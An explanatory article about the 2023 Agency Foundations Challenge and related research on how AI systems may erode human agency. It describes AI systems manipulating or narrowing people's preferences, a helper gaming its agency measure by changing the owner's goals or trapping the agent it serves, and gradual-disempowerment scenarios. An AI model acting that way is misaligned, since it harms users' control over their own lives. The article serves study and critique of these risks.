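# The Agency Foundations Challenge (Apart Research, September 2023)

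## What the Challenge was and how it ran

The Agency Foundations Challenge was a research hackathon on human agency and artificial intelligence, which Apart Research ran with the neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut from 8 to 24 September 2023. During that time, participants wrote research reports, alone or in small teams, and competed for prizes from a $10,000 pool. The organisers, Mitelut and Esben Kran of Apart, asked them to restate problems from AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals) as problems of keeping people in control of their own futures.

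The idea for the Challenge came from a paper earlier that year, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023), which argued that an AI system can do what people want and still leave them with less control over their lives. *Position* (2024), a later paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same case. Mitelut and his co-authors also proposed a new field, agency foundations, with four initial topics. The hackathon was the field's first public event.

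### Agency, intent and two similar names

Agency here means a person's real capacity to choose among worthwhile goals and to bring them about, now and later. Psychologists and neuroscientists also study a sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions are one's own. Mitelut and colleagues stress that the two differ, since a person can go on feeling in control after losing control. In their call for entries, the organisers included both in their definition of agency, as a capacity to experience control over one's actions and the world while also having real causal effect there, and to keep it for the foreseeable future. By that standard, an AI system that slowly takes over economic and political decisions depletes human agency, even if it makes everyone richer and nobody feels any less free. The organisers thought that AI safety researchers had neglected agency and tended to confuse it with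 autonomy, or with maximising some measure of benefit.

Intent alignment is the aim of building an AI system that does what the people it serves want or would approve of. Many researchers treat some version of it as the standard for safety, and Mitelut and colleagues quote several. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook, ask for behaviour that fits the operators' values and goals. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asks that a system take no action people would judge to be bad or catastrophic. Agency preservation adds the requirement that the system's actions must not reduce people's future agency, whatever those people ask for. Mitelut wants designers to make this a separate goal because an AI system can influence the wishes of the people it serves.

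Some entries also rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards so that it learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. For example, a program that plays a game thousands of times and scores a point for each win will gradually choose more of the moves that tend to come before wins.

Agency foundations is easily confused with agent foundations, an older line of alignment theory on the mathematics of goal-directed systems that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *We are confused about agency*, an essay on the culture around agent foundations, describes people who want certain work in learning theory and decision theory done before AI development goes further. Researchers in Mitelut's field, agency foundations, ask how AI systems may deplete or increase human control over the world, according to catubc's LessWrong entry *Agency Foundations*.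 The entry also covers the agency of artificial agents, so the fields overlap, but Mitelut is mainly interested in what happens to the people who have to live alongside AI.

### A weekend format over two weeks

Apart Research is an AI safety organisation that looks for new researchers by running short, open competitions, then takes promising teams into a fellowship of three to six months. In 2022 and 2023 it called the competitions Alignment Jams. They have since been renamed Apart Sprints, according to a note on the forum page *Alignment Jam*. People of any skill level formed teams of one to five and submitted a PDF report of their work for review by people working in the field. Review was anonymous. The template for the Challenge included an instruction to leave out authors' names, and that instruction still appears above the abstracts of two entries, *Discovering Agency Features as Latent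 Space Directions in LLMs via SVD* and *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*.

The Challenge was one event in a series. Apart Research counted 17 research sprints in 2023, and by November 2025 Apart Research (2025) reported a total of more than 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons and 485 reports. That averages about eleven reports per event, but we can't infer from this how many the Challenge drew.

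The Challenge lasted sixteen days, whereas Alignment Jams normally lasted a weekend, according to *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, an invitation to two others in the series. The organisers seem to have adapted an older invitation, since theirs still referred in places to "the weekend" and gave a second set of hours running from a Friday evening to a Sunday evening. Sixteen days is still not long for research. One team spent part of the first week trying to make existing software read games from Chess.com. They could not finish that work and submitted *In the Mirror* (2023), a design for a study of chess players, without an experiment.

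### From the opening talks to the prizes

The organisers planned to open at 6 pm Central European time on Friday 8 September with an introduction and talks. They announced two speakers, Mitelut and Tim Franzmeyer, and said that others would follow. Franzmeyer had worked on artificial agents that help another agent without knowing its goal, and Mitelut and colleagues had drawn on that work for one of their four topics. After the talks, people without a team could look for one, and the Challenge was to start at 7:30 pm.

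Most of the event was to take place online, with the opening talk, discussion and award ceremony on the chat platform Discord. By the time of the announcement, the University of Texas at Austin and Fixed Point in Prague were confirmed as in-person sites, and the organisers invited local AI safety groups to add their own. They aimed the event at newcomers as much as at researchers. Participants didn't need a background in AI safety, non-technical work was welcome, and teams could submit a report after only a few hours' work.

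Reports were due at 6 pm on Sunday 24 September. Other participants and what the organisers called "judges from ERO" would then review them. Prizes would follow on Sunday 1 October, and the winners would be invited to present their projects on video. The organisers hoped that people would continue their projects afterwards and publish them on forums or personal blogs.

Everything above describes what was planned. Surviving reports show that the event took place and drew entries. *In the Mirror* describes itself as a two-week project, and a footnote places the research at "The Agency Challenge, 2023". The report lists Mitelut and Kran as organisers, as do the two entries with the template line. A fourth report, the anonymous *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), is probably an entry too. Its subject fits and it is dated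 25 September 2023, the day after the deadline, but its heading does not mention the event.

It is also unclear which body "ERO" was, who judged for it, how many people took part, how many reports they submitted, and who won which prize. There is no confirmation that the talks, the two sites and the award ceremony went ahead as announced.

### The prompts and the research topics behind them

The call for entries offered four starting points, and the organisers said they were open to others:

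- Describe the preservation and enhancement of agency as an algorithm.
- Test intent, truth and interpretability (the ability to read an AI system's inner workings) against agency, and ask which of these a safe system must have, which would be enough, and which are only desirable.
- Find out how far a system can learn about agency from data, for example from records of behaviour and of internal states.
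- Take up anything else in governance, philosophy or psychology that bears on agency in dealings between people and AI.

The prompts only loosely match the four research topics that Mitelut and colleagues had proposed, two of which fall under the first prompt.

One of those two is benevolent game theory, the study of how a very powerful and well-meaning agent should behave among weaker ones. Mitelut and colleagues suppose that the powerful agent has nearly complete control of its surroundings and has learned its task perfectly, and they ask what it should then do. This sets aside the usual concern of alignment researchers, which is whether a system has learned the right goal. Their example is a mouse on a small grid, where the other squares hold basic food, better food, company, danger and something unknown. An AI system that serves the mouse's interests removes the danger, then removes other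 squares until the mouse has little more than it needs to survive. They suggest play, in which nothing of value is at stake, as the easiest case to model. Even there they find open questions, such as when the powerful agent should intervene between two others and whether it would have to monitor their internal states all the time.

Franzmeyer's work is their point of departure here. His helpers learn to increase the number of states that another agent can reach in future, on the reasoning that more choices make success likelier whatever the goal is. Mitelut and colleagues want more than a high count: the added options should improve well-being and long-term agency. They also hope that such a helper could do without direct communication, or even shared concepts, which would close off one route to manipulation. That hope looks shaky once the quality of options matters. A helper can count reachable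 states without any view on which are worth reaching, but it cannot pick out the good ones without some idea of what is good for the person. The author of *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* started from a related dissatisfaction with counting states. (Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the states it will later reach.)

The other topic under the first prompt is human rights in algorithmic form. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and formally defining what it would mean for an AI system to breach it. They single out the articles on equality, on life, liberty and personal security, on slavery, on arbitrary arrest and exile, and on freedom of opinion and information. They suggest using causal models, which represent cause and effect. They point to Richens and colleagues, who used such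 models in 2022 to define harm and argued that a system must reason about what would have happened otherwise in order to avoid causing harm. They also point to Ward's work on a formal definition of deception.

The three authors chose rights for a practical reason. They concede that probably no computer could work out how an action will change the future agency of everyone it affects, and a list of a few dozen protections can stand in for that calculation. The list suits their purposes imperfectly, because the harm that worries them most is a gradual narrowing of what people choose, caused by many small and welcome recommendations. It is hard to say which article of the Declaration any one of those recommendations would violate.

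The second prompt was about interpretability, specifically how neural networks represent agency. Mitelut and colleagues included it even though they had already taken the position that interpretability is desirable but may be neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and perhaps out of reach once AI systems acquire concepts that are alien to people. Some of the work they proposed resembles psychology. They cite a 2023 study in which Kosinski gave successive GPT models tests designed to show whether children can grasp what another person believes, and found that the later models answered more of them correctly. Mitelut and colleagues propose similar tests of how a model represents other agents and their capacity to control and change the world. The rest of the work would involve examining the network's internals, both during and after training, to find the features that represent agents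 and see how harmful outputs arise from them. *Discovering Agency Features as Latent Space Directions in LLMs via SVD* attempts this on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model.

The third prompt matches the last of the four topics, reinforcement learning from internal states, almost exactly. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Mitelut and colleagues would also let the system learn from the neural activity that produces the person's behaviour. They want to see whether this gives a more accurate picture of people's goals. They also want to know how well such a system could predict people. This second aim fits poorly with the first, because they regard a machine that can foresee a person's decisions as a threat to that person's agency, and a researcher who succeeded at the topic would have built such a machine.

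None of the four topics is specifically about governance or philosophy, which the organisers named in the open category. Psychology appears only in the tests on language models, although the paper by Mitelut and colleagues has a whole section on the psychology and neuroscience of feeling in control.

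## The argument behind the Challenge: why doing what people want may not be enough

Mitelut and colleagues argued in 2023 that a system's users will lose control of their lives even if it understands them perfectly and tries to satisfy them. Their argument doesn't assume that the system is hostile, deceptive or power-seeking.

### How satisfying people could cost them control

In the usual picture of AI safety, people judge what a system does, and designers adjust the system until people approve. Mitelut and colleagues drew this picture as a diagram of causes and effects and noticed that no arrow leads into the human judgement, which means people's wishes are treated as a fixed standard. But biology, upbringing, society and the technology people use every day all shape what they want. When Mitelut and colleagues added these influences, the diagram became a loop, because the system affects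 the people who judge it.

People may not notice when this happens. The authors think that evolution gave humans a feeling of control because, for most of history, that feeling accompanied real control and well-being. They found no biological or psychological mechanism that would preserve this link once a far more capable system was influencing people's choices.

The Agency Foundations Challenge also argues that prediction alone reduces agency, since anyone who knows what you will do next has some power over you. Its evidence that prediction will improve comes from neuroscience. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the number of single neurons that researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years, and it has since jumped to a million in mice. Nearly all the major discoveries in the field needed recordings of fewer than a hundred neurons. This evidence supports the forecast that prediction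 will improve better than it supports the claim that prediction alone reduces agency. A friend who can guess what you will order for dinner has not taken any agency from you. Prediction becomes dangerous when the predictor also has a goal and can act on the prediction to pursue it.

The last step in the argument is that a system rewarded for satisfying people gains when their wants become easier to satisfy. It has many wants to satisfy at once, and some are easier than others. A music service whose listeners like six kinds of music, depending on their mood, will make fewer mistakes if they come to like only one. Mitelut and colleagues expect systems to give more and more weight to the easy wants until the harder ones disappear. They call the result a loss of agency by design, not by accident, and they regard it as guaranteed.

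That last word is too strong, because a system gains from simplifying people's future wants only if it can influence those wants and its training rewards it for satisfying them later. Many recommendation systems plausibly meet both conditions. A system that scores each answer separately may not be rewarded for later satisfaction, although it could still narrow people's tastes as a side effect.

The authors conclude that designers should evaluate agency separately from usefulness, and that AI systems, not people, should increasingly do the evaluating. This follows from their premises, because feedback from people who can't tell when they are losing control won't protect them. But people would then be handing over a very important judgement. If a system overrules someone's wishes today to give them more options later, that person has still lost some control today.

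### Agency as a formula, and a flaw in the penalty

Mitelut and colleagues took their definition of agency from the philosophers Amartya Sen and Philip Pettit: a forward-looking ability to choose goals that serve one's well-being, without domination by others and with the means to reach those goals. To turn this into mathematics, they gave each person a set of goals, g₁ to gₖ. A function f measures how much each goal contributes to the person's agency at time t, and total agency is the sum:

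F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

After an action a, some of these values change. The function K adds up the new values, so it gives the person's agency at the next moment. K on its own would let a big gain in one goal hide a loss in another. The authors therefore defined a second version, K′, which multiplies the new value of every goal by a factor U:

K′ = U₁f(g₁) + U₂f(g₂) + … + Uₖf(gₖ)

U is 1 if the goal kept or gained value. If the goal lost value, U is a penalty factor, ζ (zeta), which the designer can set to anything down to minus infinity. Minus infinity is supposed to mean that no loss of options is acceptable. A further version, K_w, adds up the same quantity for everyone the action affects, and the system then picks an action by combining K_w with ordinary reward. (The authors write this choice as a minimisation, but the surrounding argument only makes sense if the system maximises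 the sum.)

The penalty has no effect when a goal loses all its value, because it multiplies the goal's new value by ζ, and ζ times zero is zero. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that someone has three goals worth 5, 3 and 2, for a total of 10. An AI system proposes an action that would change them to 9, 3 and 0. The person would lose the third goal completely, which K′ should prevent. But K′ comes to 9 + 3 + 0 = 12, so the system ranks the action above doing nothing.

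No finite ζ changes this, and minus infinity times zero is undefined. Negative values of ζ make matters worse for partial losses. Here is K′ for the same action with ζ at −10, if the third goal falls by different amounts:

| Third goal falls from 2 to | K′ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 12 |

The more of the goal the system destroys, the better its score, so once it has damaged a goal it has an incentive to destroy the rest. This happens because ζ multiplies what is left of the goal when it should multiply what the person lost. Subtracting three times the loss, for instance, would give 12 − 6 = 6 for the complete loss, below the 10 for doing nothing. The idea still works if the formula is corrected, but a system that followed the 2023 formula as written would not preserve agency. The 2024 version of the paper also contains a formal definition, which may or may not have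 the same problem.

### What the simulations found

The authors also ran simulations with simple artificial agents in place of people. The agents used temporal-difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate slightly after each result.

The first simulation had no AI influence. An agent could choose among four actions. The first always gave a reward of 1, the second gave 4 a quarter of the time, the third gave 10 a tenth of the time, and the fourth gave 100 one time in a hundred. The average reward was 1 for all four, so a perfectly informed agent would have no reason to favour any of them. But with a learning rate of 0.1 over 10,000 steps, the agents preferred them 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively.

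The learning rate helps explain why. At 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. A payout of 100 raises a low estimate by about 10, but after 22 tries without another payout, only a tenth of that increase remains. So the agent spends long stretches undervaluing the rarest prize. The differences are modest, but they show that preferences can fail to match what the options are worth even when nobody interferes.

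The second simulation added an AI. The values of the four actions now drifted at random, to represent gradual change in the world. The AI worked out which action was best for the agent, suggested it, and slightly raised its value. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random drift. Yet by the end of the run, one action dominated and the agent had almost stopped choosing the other three. The agent also earned much more reward than it would have without the AI.

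Each nudge is only a two-hundredth of a random step, but nudges in the same direction add up, while random steps mostly cancel out. If the drift is a plain random walk, a value typically ends up about 100 step-lengths from where it began after 10,000 steps, because distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. The 10,000 nudges over that period add up to 50 step-lengths. The AI's influence is thus about half as large as that of chance, and it always favours the leader.

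Other researchers have suggested that a recommender should work from a fixed record of what a person originally valued, so that it can't follow the changes it causes in those values. Mitelut and colleagues tried this and got similar results; an AI with an out-of-date record of someone's values still pushes them in some direction.

Much of this result was built into the simulation, which assumes that a suggestion makes the suggested action more valuable and that the AI always suggests the current favourite. Feedback of that kind will usually produce a single winner, just as a shop that gives its best shelf to its best-selling product will sell still more of it. An AI that made neglected options more valuable would produce the opposite result. The simulation does show that narrowing can occur without a hidden goal or any misunderstanding of people's values, since the simulated AI had neither.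 It can't show how often real systems behave this way.

The simulation and the formula also define loss differently. The simulation counts a loss when an agent stops choosing three of its four options, whereas K′ counts one only when an option becomes less valuable. An AI that made one option much better and left the others unchanged would therefore raise F without penalty, even if the person never chose anything else again. The simulation would count this as a loss of agency, though whether it is one is a real philosophical question.

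### Objections, and how the authors answer them

An obvious objection is that nobody could compute any of this. The authors largely agree, which is why they suggested a list of human rights as a substitute. They add that estimating agency is at least a different task from checking whether an output is true or matches someone's intent, and that a system could estimate agency without being interpretable.

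It could also halt progress. Almost any new technology closes off some options for someone, and with ζ at minus infinity, a single loss to one person would rule it out. A milder ζ avoids this, but then a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Adding reward and agency in one sum makes them compete, although Mitelut and colleagues describe them as separate, non-competing objectives. The designer then has to decide how much agency a given benefit is worth.

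Some people might also ask why real control matters if they are comfortable and feel free. The Agency Foundations Challenge argues that feeling free was only ever useful because it came with real control. Without that control, nothing would stop a system from reducing human life to the minimum needed for survival, and people would no longer hold political, economic or social power if they later wanted to change course. This is a good answer to anyone who worries about the system making mistakes, but it is less persuasive to someone who believes the system will go on looking after people well.

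Probably the best criticism of the 2023 argument came from a forum reader, who said that people value having good options, so an AI system that really learned human values would learn to preserve those options. On this view, agency is one human value among others and needs no theory of its own. Mitelut replied that agency has to come first, and probably has to be kept outside ordinary optimisation, because a system under pressure will otherwise trade it away. Mitelut added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shift.

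The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it also applies to Mitelut's own proposal. If strong optimisation distorts every value a system pursues, it will also distort the system's measure of agency. The table above gives a small example, in which a system that strongly optimised K′ would learn to eliminate any goal it had already damaged.

### From the 2024 paper to a call to stop safety research

The 2024 version, *Position*, has the same three authors but a more cautious abstract. In 2023 they wrote that agency needs to be a separate objective from the start, but in 2024 they wrote only that it "may need to be separated". The new abstract no longer mentions the simulations or the proposal that AI systems should take over from people in evaluating agency, and it gives more attention to how others can manipulate human intent.

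*Position* also puts more weight on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and gives it as the formal reason for agency loss. It argues that as people set AI systems harder problems, removing human control becomes the best available solution. Mitelut put this more simply in an online discussion the day after presenting the work at the conference in Vienna, saying that if an AI system can't find a way to give you what you want, it will eventually find a way to change what you want.

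The discussion was about *the case for stopping ai safety research*, a post Mitelut published in May 2024. Mitelut argued that AI systems currently fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures will leave only failures that people can't understand or anticipate. Mitelut also argued that safety researchers do valuable work for AI companies for free and speed up the development of more capable systems. Within five to seven years, Mitelut expected AI to be trained on large sets of human biometric and neural data, which would make it much better at social understanding and much riskier. Mitelut thought that stopping safety research, or moving it inside organisations that could keep it secure, would slow development somewhat and leave companies to face public anger while the harm was still manageable.

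Many commenters disagreed. One supposed that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10%. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, and this halved their pace, the world would lose half of its safety work. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally skilled and that safety research is worth something, and Mitelut doubts the second assumption. Another commenter pointed out that the research directions in Mitelut's own paper look like normal AI safety research. When a third observed that the complaint applied to work such as interpretability and testing but not to less popular approaches, Mitelut conceded that a one-minute post had left out some nuance.

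In the exchange most relevant to agency, a commenter called Seth thought that any working form of intent alignment must already rule out deliberately changing people's intent. Seth thought an AI system would need to understand what manipulation is and avoid it, but would not have to work out anyone's deepest wishes, because it could follow instructions and check with the person when unsure. Mitelut answered that intent is among the most complicated things there are, and that humanity has a decent list of things to avoid but little agreement on what a good long-term future looks like.

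Seth's proposal avoids that difficulty and would deal with deliberate manipulation. It would help less with the process in the simulation, where the AI only made good suggestions, thousands of times, without trying to change anyone.

### Gradual disempowerment

Since 2025, the idea that people could lose control slowly, without any AI system rebelling, has attracted much more attention. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave it the name that many researchers now use. The paper starts from institutions, whereas Mitelut and colleagues started from the individual mind. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought to function. For example, most people have money to buy coffee because someone needs their labour. In the United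 States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People might still grow richer for a while through investments or state payments, even as their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

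They do not expect one institution to fix the problems in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves an economic problem, but its citizens then depend on it for money and it no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence law and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Mitelut's, that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its users ask. They do not draw on his work, and their long survey of related work cites neither his papers nor agency foundations. They do cite *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on slow loss of control, as a forerunner. Mitelut recommended the same essay to Seth as similar work.

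These different starting points lead to different remedies. Mitelut and colleagues want each AI system to weigh how its actions affect human agency. That could help with a recommender that narrows its users' tastes. It would help less with competition between firms, because replacing one accountant barely changes anyone's future, and a company whose AI refused to do it might lose business to a company whose AI agreed. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, since the more such limits cost, the more people will try to get around them. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

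*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of the gradual accounts, Kulveit and colleagues' and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock brings it down. It argues that such accounts assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mitelut's argument depends on a similar assumption, that AI systems grow steadily more capable and nobody steps in. The assumption about AI is easier to defend than the one about people, because a society's loss of control may itself provoke strikes, new laws or a change of government. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility, but argue that the same process would weaken those responses too.

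Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), several of whom were at Apart Research, build on both lines of thought in *HumanAgencyBench*. They cite the 2023 paper by Mitelut and colleagues and Kulveit's as examples of concern about disempowerment. The team tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated requests to see whether the models asked clarifying questions, corrected misinformation, left important decisions to the user, encouraged learning, kept social boundaries and avoided manipulating the user's values. Overall support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on that last measure.

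The manipulation test measures something close to what Mitelut worries about. A simulated user states an unusual preference, such as one involving palindromes, and describes a choice between following it and getting something conventional, such as money. The model loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional option. This pushes an unusual preference towards a common one, which is how narrowing might begin. But Sturgeon and colleagues scored the models' replies to simulated users, so we can't tell from their results whether real people's preferences would change, or how far they would narrow after thousands of such conversations.

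## Entries on helping someone whose goals are unknown

Two of the surviving reports deal with how to help a person without knowing what they want. A helper can still be useful if it keeps many outcomes within the person's reach. For example, a host who doesn't know a guest's plans can leave out a key, a map and a bus timetable, which will help most guests whatever they plan to do. An AI system that isn't trying to satisfy particular wants also has less to gain from changing them, which was the danger Mitelut and colleagues saw.

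### Counting what a person can reach

Researchers often measure a person's reach by their empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Formally, it is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

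E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state after those actions. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose someone stands in a corridor with eight doors, each leading to a different room. Her empowerment is 3 bits, because her choice of door determines which of eight rooms she ends up in, and 2³ = 8. If someone locks four of the doors, it falls to 2 bits. It would be zero if all the doors led to the same hall, or if a trapdoor dropped her into a random room whatever she did, because empowerment counts only the differences her own actions make.

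Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. Empowerment didn't suit them, because computing it requires a simulator of the environment and a list of the other agent's possible actions. They tried three simpler measures of what they call choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states that the other agent, the leader, can reach within n steps.
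- Entropic choice also takes into account how likely each of those states is, given how the leader usually behaves.
- Immediate choice looks one step ahead. It is high when the leader might take any of several actions and low when its next move is nearly certain.

The helper's reward is the leader's choice, now and in later steps. It gets nothing for the leader's success.

In one test on a small grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance to the passage because a dead end offers few options. Helpers that looked further ahead didn't block it. Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method by Du and colleagues, passed both tests only when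 it looked exactly two steps ahead.

The helpers also did well in more complex games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper rewarded for giving the leader more choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected a leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mostly when a pursuer catches the leader. In a third, non-spatial game, the helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, who each wanted only two kinds. Attempts to consume a resource failed about 34% of the time when the helper acted at random and 7–8% of the time when it maximised choice, the same rate as with a helper trained on what the consumers wanted.

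In the apple and tag games, however, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its trained policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so the helpers didn't have to work it out by watching the leader.

### Possible goals in place of possible states

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* begins with two faults in counting reachable states. A count treats all states alike, so someone could raise your score by giving you a million new ways to make yourself suffer, or endless ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. It also includes states you couldn't reach on purpose. Anyone can in principle turn a Rubik's Cube into any of its arrangements, but most people don't know how. Klyubin's formula has the same problem. Because the cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, the formula gives its owner roughly 65 bits of empowerment whether or not they can solve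 it. The paper's other example is someone who can nudge three stars orbiting each other. Tiny nudges lead to very different futures, but nobody can choose which one.

The author's remedy starts from a single goal, expressed as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The question is how well things turn out, on average, when the person tries to make U as high as possible. Near misses then earn partial credit, and outcomes the person can't aim at earn none. But nobody knows yet which U the person will settle on, so the author replaces the single U with a probability distribution p over all the candidates. Reconstructed from the author's description, the measure is:

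V = Σ p(U) × E[U | the person pursues U]

The sum runs over every candidate U, and E here means expected value. Like Mitelut and colleagues' formula for agency, this formula sums over a person's goals, but it weights each goal by the probability that the person will adopt it.

In an invented example, a helper looks after an empty plot of land. Its owner will eventually want a garden with probability 0.5, a workshop with probability 0.3, or parking with probability 0.2. The middle columns give the utility the owner can expect under each goal.

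| What the helper does now | Garden (0.5) | Workshop (0.3) | Parking (0.2) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a garden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Builds a bit of everything | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clears the plot and waits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clearing the plot is the best choice only because the owner will find out what they want. If they never did, waiting would gain them nothing, and the helper should build a bit of everything. The author likewise argues that uncertainty is a reason to keep options open when it will shrink over time, but only a reason to look for the best average result when it is permanent.

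Irrelevant options add very little to the sum. If the helper also gave the owner a way to flood the plot, a count of reachable states would go up, but V would barely change, because the owner is very unlikely to want a flood.

The author illustrated the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid and can easily get one permanently stuck. In this version, each box had to go to a target of its own colour, but some boxes stayed purple for two steps before their real colour appeared. A small reinforcement learning agent learned to wait for the colour before pushing. In a second example, worked by hand, a helper had five steps to free a box for a human who would then take over. If the helper pushed the box into a large room, the human could put it in eight places (3 bits), compared with only two or three (at most 1.6 bits) if the helper pushed it into a corridor. But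 the targets were in the corridor, and the human could never have brought the box back from the room.

Neither example tests a helper that maximises V. The agent that waited was solving its own puzzle, and the author ran out of time to add a second player for it to assist.

Nearly everything now depends on p, and on who chooses the final goal and how. The author leaves this "uncomfortably open", but for now would include a very wide range of goals with nearly equal probabilities. Any willing person or group could submit a goal, written as a computer program that reads agreed public data and returns a single number for how good the world is. People should be able to change their minds later. They might also lie about their goals to gain influence, and the author would accept that this temptation exists and try to put liars at a disadvantage.

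A helper could also cheat by changing p. Clearing the plot scores 0.9, but if the helper first talked the owner into definitely wanting a garden, planting one would score 1. Mitelut and colleagues worried about this incentive, and it reappears here in a measure meant to keep options open. The author saw the problem and suggested limiting how fast p may change to some number of bits per year, but that would slow honest changes of mind as much as manipulation.

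V also doesn't depend on who does the work. If an AI system carried out every wish perfectly, V would be as high as possible even if people no longer did anything for themselves. The author isn't sure that this matters, and suggests that people who want to do things themselves could include that in U.

### A helper that cannot see the goal

*Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* is more of an experiment. Its anonymous authors built a two-player game on a grid divided by a wall, with two doors and one key. The leader tries to reach a goal on the far side, and the helper's job is to make that possible. At each step the leader plans a route towards the goal, assuming the helper will stand still, then makes the first move and plans again. The helper sees a low-resolution picture of the grid that doesn't show the goal.

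The helper could not see the goal, but during training it lost reward in proportion to the leader's distance from the goal, so every reward carried some information about where the goal was. Once trained, the helper could work without seeing the goal. However, training a real assistant this way would require a measure of how close people were to getting what they wanted, which Franzmeyer's method doesn't need.

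Training lasted a million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per game. Helpers that couldn't see the goal learned to help, but more slowly than helpers that could see it.

The more interesting result is about people with unusual goals. In some runs the goal could appear anywhere beyond the doors, in others only in the top or bottom row, and in others again mostly in one of those two rows. If most leaders want to go to the top row, a helper can do well by serving only them. To prevent this, the authors stored the starting positions of earlier games and replayed the unusual ones more often. They tested the best helper from each kind of training on ten games with goals mostly at the top and ten with goals mostly at the bottom:

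| Training, with goals mostly at the top | Successes, mostly top | Successes, mostly bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With unusual games replayed | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten games are too few to reliably distinguish 6 from 4. A jump from 0 to 7 is probably not due to luck in the test games, but another training run might have produced a different result.

Replaying unusual games has much the same effect as changing p in the other entry's formula. A goal with a probability of 5% adds little to V, so a helper that maximises V will tend to neglect people with rare goals. Making the probabilities more equal protects those people, though the helper may then serve the majority less well.

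As a baseline, the authors also trained a helper with Franzmeyer's choice reward. It learned almost nothing, which surprised them, and they suspected a fault in their own implementation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

The team had only begun to study goals that change during a game. They worried that a helper could become too sure of what the leader wants. If the goal stayed in one place in a corridor, they expected the helper to block the way out, because the leader moved a little erratically and would get more reward if it couldn't wander off. If the goal kept moving, trapping the leader would no longer increase its reward. In practice the helper mostly stood still. The team attributed this to the constant penalties for distance and began testing a less frequent reward, but the Challenge ended before they got far.

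Neither entry has a known follow-up, whether a paper, a post or a fellowship project.

### When more options make things worse

The main difficulty for all this work is that people aren't always better off with more options. Long menus are tiring, and some options are dangerous. A gambler who is trying to quit may want the casino to turn them away. By Franzmeyer's measure of immediate choice, someone who is one step from the only thing they want has almost no choice, because their next move is obvious. A helper might therefore score better by leading them away from it.

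The best reply is to count only what a person would actually manage to achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure an individual's power as:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the chance that the person will reach goal g, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, makes reliable options count for more. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, as before. Two certain goals give 1 bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

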